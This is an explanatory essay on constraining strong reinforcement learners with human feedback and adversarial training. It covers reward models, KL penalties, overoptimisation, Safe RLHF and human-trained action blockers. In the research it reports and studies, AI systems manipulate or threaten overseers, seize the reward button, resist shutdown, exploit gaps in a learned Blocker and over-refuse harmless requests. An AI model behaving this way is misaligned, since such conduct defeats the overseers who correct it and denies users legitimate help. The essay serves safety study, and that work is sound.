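# Can Human Feedback and Adversarial Examples Constrain a Strong Reinforcement Learner Without Making It Much Less Useful?

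## What is the proposal, and what would count as success?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program improves through trial and reward. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The action changes the surroundings, and the cycle repeats. The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect to collect over time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds. At every step the reward equals the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so training favours policies that push the diamonds in and leave the rocks out.

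Few useful tasks have a reward that can be written as a formula, and nobody can write one for a helpful answer, so designers often let people supply the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) repeatedly showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. From these comparisons, agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the reward function, although people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. Developers now use the same idea to train chatbots. A survey, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), divides the method into two parts. First, a reward model learns from human rankings to score each answer, and then reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement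 Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the method the tool most associated with rapid progress in "post-training", which is everything developers do to a language model after its first large-scale training on web text. The overseers are the people who judge, with or without an AI to help them.

An adversarial example is an input or situation chosen because it makes a system fail. In adversarial training, developers look for such cases, train the system to behave well on them, then look for new ones. The proposal is to apply both human feedback and adversarial examples to a strong reinforcement learner, one capable enough to find ways to get reward that its designers never thought of. The hope is that the learner avoids harmful behaviour and remains worth using.

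### The strawberry and the button

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a version of this proposal in *Emergency learning*. He asked what he would try if he knew that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, was six months away. In his deliberately simple example, a reinforcement learner has to move a strawberry safely onto a plate. A person nearby inspects what the AI does and presses a button that delivers the reward.

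The weakness is that only the button's signal enters the training. When the AI works as intended, the strawberry lands on the plate, the person sees it and approves, and the person presses the button to send the signal. Any other way of getting the button pressed, or of producing the signal without a press, earns the same reward as moving the strawberry. The AI could trick or threaten the person, or take over the button. Armstrong thought that a superintelligent AI would probably be able to do such things, and that this reward function would require it to.

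Everitt and colleagues put the same point formally by separating the intended reward, which would encourage the task itself, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. The two match only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent doesn't interfere with the reward process. Such interference is called tampering, and where people's judgements train the reward function, interfering with those judgements is feedback tampering. They cite a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats soon pressed the button that worked the electrode so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues give the example of a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish until it realises that it can simply take the fish. They add that an agent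 which maximises reward over a long future would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since a shutdown would end the reward.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the general name for getting unearned reward. It divides this into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in how the reward is specified, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward. An AI that hid a crushed strawberry under a whole one would be gaming an overseer who looks only from above. The overseer could fix that by looking more closely, but this wouldn't help with an AI that has wired the reward button shut, because the reward no longer depends on what the overseer sees.

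One reader of Armstrong's post rejected the whole worry on the ground that "reward is not the optimization target", the title of an essay by Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking came just before it during training. On this account, an AI rewarded for picking up trash develops stronger trash-related thoughts. If it then works out that pressing the button would cause a reward, it also sees that pressing would only make it more inclined to press again, and nothing in its training has made it want to become so inclined.

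This is a gap in Armstrong's argument. Everitt and colleagues do not close it, because they define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises its reward signal, and Turner doubts that training will produce such an agent. "Mandated" is therefore too strong for an agent that has only ever got its presses honestly. But Turner's reasoning depends on that honest history. If the AI once gets a press by distracting the person, the reward strengthens distraction just as it would have strengthened careful handling of fruit, because the signal is the same in both cases.

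How much this matters depends on how capable the AI is. *Reward button alignment* says that an AI that wants only to have its button pressed can still do useful work until it becomes able to manipulate people into pressing the button or seize it. To address this, Armstrong proposed adding labelled examples of rewards that should not count, including hypothetical examples too dangerous to stage. He did not claim that this was certain to work, and he thought it safer to use the method to stop an AI from taking extreme or manipulative actions than to use it to tell the AI how to behave in unforeseen circumstances.

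### A test for success

Armstrong's setup shows what could go wrong but doesn't specify how to measure success. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments on human preferences, had offered a measure in a short essay from May 2016, which he reposted as *Learning with catastrophes* (2019). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

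In the model an agent works through a series of episodes. Each episode yields a transcript, which lists everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. A judge, whom Christiano calls the oracle, can look at any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge might be a quality-assurance analyst. Invented transcripts are allowed too, so training can start before the agent has met the real world at all. Once the agent is acting in the world, however, it cannot consult the judge, because nobody has time to review each action before it happens. One catastrophic transcript in a real episode means that the algorithm has failed. (In a second version the agent first goes through a batch of training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later conduct counts.)

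How good an algorithm is then depends on the probability of a catastrophic failure and the total reward if none occurs. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a car that never leaves the garage avoids catastrophic failures but isn't useful.

The usual standard in reinforcement learning is the best policy in some class, whatever that policy does. Christiano weakened it to the best of the policies in that class that never make a catastrophic decision. The choice of standard affects any verdict on usefulness. Suppose the best delivery car earns an average reward of 0.95 but occasionally races through a residential street, the best car that never does so earns 0.90, and the trained car earns 0.85. By Christiano's standard, the trained car falls short by 0.05. A customer who compares it with the reckless car will see a shortfall of 0.10, half of which comes from not being reckless and would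 remain however good the training became.

Christiano's later essay *Low stakes alignment* shows why catastrophes need a separate measure. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Overseers can then let the system err, collect the data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to come within about ρk√T of the total value that a well-behaved system would have achieved. The average shortfall per decision would then be about ρk/√T, which approaches zero as T grows. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the whole stake and the bound guarantees nothing.

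In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define an agent's payoff at each step as its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. They multiply these payoffs, rather than adding them as ordinary learning theory does, to get the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at every step has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

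Christiano's model depends on a large assumption that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Without this assumption, the standard is meaningless. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the assumption fails if the environment can do anything computable and the judge looks only at outcomes. For any outcome the judge would mark as catastrophic, some possible environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe. For the assumption to hold, either the environment must have limits or the judge must consider the agent's actions.

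The commenter rmoehn replied that Christiano had provided for this. The judge sees both actions and observations, and should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations that we have a right to expect it to handle. Shah answered that he was asking what a working judge would have to be like. A judge who follows those two conditions has to decide whether the agent can be held responsible, and the model then covers only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen. He thought this amounted to training robust corrigibility, roughly a dependable readiness to accept human correction, and fell short of never letting a catastrophe happen. They agreed that the essay should have flagged this demand on the judge. This narrower aim has some merit, because an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would, as rmoehn pointed out, spend much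 of its effort on prediction and defence and neglect its actual task.

Judging the learner also becomes harder as it grows stronger. Christiano wrote that a human can judge a weak system, but a powerful one might do catastrophic things that look inoffensive. He wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI more competent than the system being trained.

Jessica Taylor proposed a variant that drops the absolute ban. *Online Learning 2*, a write-up of her idea, treats reward and catastrophic risk as separate functions and uses a very small number, the risk tolerance, to set how much risk is acceptable for a given gain in reward. Success means coming close to the best achievable mixture. Taylor keeps a version of Christiano's assumption, that at least one available option carries no risk. She allows catastrophic choices during an exploration phase because they happen in simulation or on paper,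 but this would be unsafe if the AI could escape from the simulation.

### What "much less useful" could mean

Christiano's second measure combines everything that reduces reward into one number and leaves out the resources used in training. AI safety writers use a broader term, the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra cost of making a system aligned (getting it to do what people intend) compared with an unaligned alternative, including developers' time, computing and lost performance. The tax ranges from zero, where a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment destroys all performance. Many papers use the term only for lost ability. When judging usefulness, it helps to separate lost ability, refusals of harmless work, and the labour, computing and delay that training requires.

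Lost ability means that the system tries and does worse. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as a drop in performance on some capability from Z to a lower Z′. He suggests measuring the tax by how much more computing the aligned model must use, when answering, to get back to Z. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent, though counting only the three additional answers, as his first example does, gives 30. The tax can also be negative. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback, to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. "Much less useful" in this sense would mean a fall in ability that could not be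 reversed with extra computing, or only with more than anyone would be willing to use.

Refusal differs from lost ability because the model can still do the task. Leike counts refusal as part of lost performance, citing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Rivals with fewer safeguards spread more widely, although he warns that they differed in other ways too. It is better to count refusals separately, because a model can keep its full score on a mathematics test and still refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses, and extra computing doesn't recover that answer. When a system declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, researchers call this over-refusal. A system would be much less useful in this sense if it refused a large share of ordinary requests, or nearly all of those from one profession.

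The overseer of a strong learner may make it less useful by rejecting proposals that no one can evaluate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument no one can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do. An overseer who always rejects such proposals limits the system to what humans can understand and leaves any ability beyond that unused.

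The people who build and supervise the system have to supply the labour and computing and accept the delay. Christiano and colleagues needed about an hour of human time to train the novel behaviours in their 2017 experiments, but language models need far more. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He reports that the process took about nine months the first time and about three once the data and code were in place. These figures date from the early years of chatbots, and he expected the methods used then to stop working on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

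Supervision may also have to continue after training. Plaut and colleagues model an agent that, unlike Christiano's, can ask a mentor for help while it acts. They proved that in general an algorithm must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. An agent can avoid both outcomes if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones and the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. Then the rate of questions and the risk beyond the mentor's own both fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result, under comparable assumptions, to an agent that must earn reward as well as stay safe. Where those assumptions fail, a machine could be skilled and willing but still much less useful, because someone must always be available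 to answer its questions.

How much usefulness a system can acceptably lose depends on what it is used for. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If the research would otherwise take computing worth 1 per cent of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises that to 11 per cent. Delay is harder to accept. If alignment work falls behind the growth of AI's abilities, Leike wrote, people would have to slow or pause that growth, and he expected coordinating such a pause to be very difficult. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* assesses date separately from performance and cost. It rates training state-of-the-art AI to have human values as very competitive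 on performance but not very competitive on date, because getting it right would probably take longer than the alternatives.

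## How does human feedback limit what a reinforcement learner does?

Human feedback limits a learner mainly through the reward. A language model produces far more answers during training than people can read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them and use it to score the rest. They also penalize the learner for moving away from its starting policy, which keeps it near the behaviour people have judged. Overseers can also score harm separately from helpfulness, or block an action before the learner carries it out.

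### Learning a reward from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good examples. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers then assume that each answer has a hidden score and that the choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores. The most common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

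probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, people choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95 per cent.

The reward model is often a copy of the starting language model with an added layer that outputs a single score for each answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

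Because only the differences between scores matter, the scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted choice. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the answer to others, not that it is acceptable. When both answers are harmful, the person still has to pick one, and the reward model learns only to score that answer higher than the other.

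The reward model also has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that people compared. If the starting policy gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, a thousand pairwise comparisons will contain about two examples of it. The learner may later give that kind of answer constantly if the reward model scores it too high.

### A charge for moving away from the starting policy

To limit the damage from bad guesses, developers don't train the policy on the learned reward alone. They train it to maximise

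average learned reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, so an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start is penalized by about 2.3 × β. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

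This is still the textbook method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the KL penalty, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

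Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call this policy the target, the objective for any policy can be rewritten as β × log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the target. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the learner does best by matching the target exactly. Real training only approaches the target, because Z is a sum over every possible answer and would take too much computation for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, so that developers can train on the comparisons directly without a separate reward model.

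An invented example shows what the formula does when the reward model makes a mistake. An agent can take a slow but harmless action, a good action or a harmful action, and at the start it takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4, but they are really worth 0, 1 and −10. Its scores wrongly predict that people would choose the harmful action over the good one about 95 per cent of the time.

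| β | Slow | Good | Harmful | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 54% | 46% | 0.24% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 47% | 52% | 0.58% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 34% | 62% | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.24% | 99.7% | −9.97 |

At β = 0.25 the limit on policy change is loose, and the agent takes the harmful action almost every time. Raising β to 1 cuts this to 3.1 per cent and leaves the good action at 62 per cent. At β = 4 the harmful action falls to 0.24 per cent, but the good action falls to 46 per cent, not far above its starting rate. A tighter limit makes the agent safer by undoing part of what it learned, including useful behaviour.

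Even the tightest limit doesn't make this agent safer than it was before training. As β grows, the harmful action's probability falls towards its starting value of 0.1 per cent but never below it, because the reward model still favours that action. At β = 4, the agent has a 91 per cent chance of taking the harmful action at least once in a thousand independent actions. Christiano's test allows no catastrophes, so this agent would very probably fail it.

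The loss of usefulness comes from the reward model's mistake. If the model had scored the harmful action −4, developers could have safely set β at 0.25. The agent would then take the good action 97 per cent of the time and the harmful one about five times in a trillion. How much usefulness this method gives up for safety therefore depends on how wrong the reward model is about the worst actions, which developers don't know when they choose β.

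### When a higher score means worse behaviour

As β falls in the table, the average true value rises and then drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. They called it overoptimisation, which means optimising an imperfect measure so hard that what it was supposed to measure gets worse.

Measuring this curve with human judges would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

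They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured as a gain over the start, followed these formulas:

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

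The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimisation helps, and b is the rate at which the reward model's errors offset that help. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 55, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before training on feedback. The reward model's score keeps rising, so developers who watch only that score will not notice the decline.

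Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the true reward falls. A fall requires errors in the reward model that grow as the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors would not be enough to cause a fall. If the errors are independent of true quality and both follow a bell curve, picking high scores partly picks lucky errors but still raises true quality. With equal spread in quality and error, for instance, half of any apparent gain would be real.

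Although the KL penalty is a standard part of the method, Gao and colleagues found that changing its strength did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty affects how far the policy moves along the curve of gold reward against distance, and only a better reward model can raise that curve. Larger reward models and more data both raised it, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing.

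The size of the learner made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mild evidence against the idea that a stronger learner will exploit a reward model sooner. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought future systems might be able to, and warned that their formulas could then stop holding.

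The same problem occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as the one Rafailov and colleagues proposed, using GPT-4's verdicts on the answers as the true reward. The formula again fitted the rise and fall in true reward well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

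### Tests with more feedback and newer models

Developers can collect new judgements as the policy changes and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add b × d × log k to the gain if the constants stay the same between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy wrote new pairs of answers, a simulated judge labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again.

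Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried. The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so each round takes more computation than the last. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but left less room for improvement, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The models were small, with a policy of 410 million parameters and a judge of 7 billion, so larger systems may need a different number of rounds.

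More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should be allowed to move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their simplified model each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. They proved that the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

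where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling. If K is small, the policy cannot move far enough to use what people have taught the reward model. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further movement cannot raise the ceiling, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

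Aouad and colleagues tested their law with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the best achievable gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, that 500-fold increase would raise the gain by about 40 per cent, because logarithms grow very slowly.

In the experiments, smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain. Plain log M fitted the smallest models nearly as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root in particular. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, and they name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test. Their theory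 also concerns average reward, so it doesn't limit how bad a rare answer can be.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softened version of best-of-n sampling and finds that when the reward model has errors, an intermediate amount of optimisation gives the best guarantee.

A policy can start behaving badly while its KL divergence stays low. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the reward it was trained on rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer, cited more sources and used more legal language, and its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points.

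Gao and colleagues had already noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. They also noted that best-of-n and reinforcement learning increase KL at such different rates that their KL values shouldn't be compared. There is also a proof that a KL penalty can fail outright when the reward model's errors are extreme enough. To know whether the policy has gone wrong, a developer therefore has to check its behaviour against something other than the reward it was trained on.

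### A separate score for harm

When raters compare answers using a single preference score, they have to decide how much to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the reward model's training data doesn't record how they decided. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, avoided this by asking raters separate questions. Raters first marked each answer as safe if it raised no concern in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels give the cost model a zero point, which a reward model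 lacks, and training pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

The aim is to maximise helpfulness while keeping cost within a limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote this as a rule that every answer must have a cost of zero or less. They considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. The policy receives the helpfulness reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is within the limit, so the penalty is no larger than necessary.

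This can work much better than tightening the KL penalty. In the three-action example, the harmful action had taken over at β = 0.25. With β unchanged, a cost model could give the harmful action a cost of 1 and the others 0, with average cost limited to 0.001. When λ reaches about 3.2, the harmful action falls back to 0.1 per cent, and the agent takes the good action 97 per cent of the time. Achieving similar safety through β alone would have left the good action below 46 per cent, because the KL penalty penalises every change, while the cost model penalises only the harmful action. But the cost model must detect the harm, because no value of λ will help if it gives the harmful action a cost of 0.

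Dai and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. They trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that got past the model's defences and added them to the training data. On their own set of test prompts, the share of answers that raters judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

Helpfulness also improved. Human judges compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a 364-point lead means winning about 89 per cent of comparisons. The model did not become less useful overall, but Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point with much room to improve in both respects.

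Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty for harmful responses, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low weights made the models more helpful but less safe, and very high weights did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models were still less helpful and less safe than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

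A limit on average cost is weak protection against catastrophes because many safe answers can offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is −0.49 and the policy has kept within a limit of zero. The cost model also misclassified the safety of about 15 per cent of test answers in the second and third rounds. The final rate of harmful answers was 2.45 per cent, or roughly one in 41, on prompts chosen to be difficult. That is a large improvement for a chatbot that people can correct later, but it would be useless as protection against something that must never happen.

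Later work has tried to strengthen the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. One requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs, whereas Safe RLHF constrains only the mean. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is writing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of the moving multiplier. All of these methods still rely on a learned model to recognise harm.

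### Blocking actions before they happen

Every method so far teaches the agent through the consequences of its actions, so the agent learns that an action is catastrophic only after taking it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a more direct approach, in which a person watches the agent and stops catastrophic actions before they take effect.

At each step the agent proposes an action. If a person overseeing it considers the action catastrophic, they replace it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After a few hours, the researchers train a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it oversees the agent from then on. They first set the Blocker's threshold for blocking an action low as a precaution, which causes it to block many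 harmless actions, and then raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game.

Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the agent for about four and a half hours per game, and the agent then trained under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to treat as one. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a bird runs from a coyote, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person could prevent each of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game.

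Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and played almost as well as agents without oversight. The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

They compared this with an agent that received a huge penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions were no longer blocked once the person stopped watching. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. It still caused them at a low rate. Once it learned to avoid the zone, it stopped receiving penalties, and it gradually forgot what it had learned as training continued. The probability that it would take a catastrophic action drifted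 between one in a billion and 30 per cent. The rate reached zero only when the researchers stopped training the agent and removed the randomness from its choices. This is a strong reason to leave the block in place for an agent that keeps learning.

Road Runner was harder. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The reward therefore favored getting past the Blocker. The agent rarely died until, after 16 million frames, it learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the Blocker did not stop the agent. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. AI safety writers call this a nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the closest alternative that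 a prohibition fails to cover.

The agent tried actions partly at random, and reward strengthened whatever worked, so ordinary learning amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes, without any intent to deceive. Saunders and colleagues then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. But that rate still produces many deaths over a training run of millions of frames, and a more capable agent would presumably need fewer attempts to find another mistake.

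Labour was the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. That comes to about four and a half hours. It took so little time because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

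The better a learner already behaves, the longer it takes to collect examples of its failures by waiting for them. The wait is also long when failures happen only far into a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a person would have needed at least a year to oversee it. Agents that learn from less experience would shorten the wait in such games, but they would also learn sooner to avoid the catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples.

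Robotics researchers still use human intervention but have started to automate more of it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most such systems, the operator monitors the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correction. It hands those tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a last resort. This reduces the operator's work, but the operator then depends on a learned overseer, which could have gaps of its own.

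Saunders and colleagues suggested that overseers could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, if a reliable signal calls them back before the agent meets a new danger. They also proposed looking for catastrophes on purpose, using agents that explore aggressively early in training or practise causing catastrophes in simulation. The Blocker would then get many more examples of failure per hour of human work.

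## Do examples of bad behaviour teach a general rule or only block the cases shown?

More examples of failure make a learner safer only if they also change what it does in situations it hasn't been shown. The Blocker in Road Runner learned from 20,000 frames and still missed the corner of the screen where the agent could gain by dying. AI safety writers disagree about whether such a miss is a gap that any list of examples would leave or an ordinary learning error that better examples would correct.

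### Why a ban tends to produce a substitute

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic view in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. An AI picks an action because it scores better than the alternatives, and similar actions usually score well for the same reasons. If designers penalise that action, the AI moves to the most similar one the penalty doesn't cover.

His example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it can consider more options, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it plans research into a new one. As they keep widening the ban, it considers building a separate machine to give out heroin, then paying people to do it,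 then running an advertising campaign. Finally it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices it could alter people's brains to produce opiates constantly.

Some invented scores show why the penalties achieve so little. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, a new drug 97 and telling jokes 40. The penalty lowers heroin's score to 0, so the AI chooses cocaine and loses only two points. The penalty therefore has little effect on what the AI is trying to do. The AI will choose jokes only after the programmers have penalised every option that scores above 40, including options the AI hasn't thought of yet.

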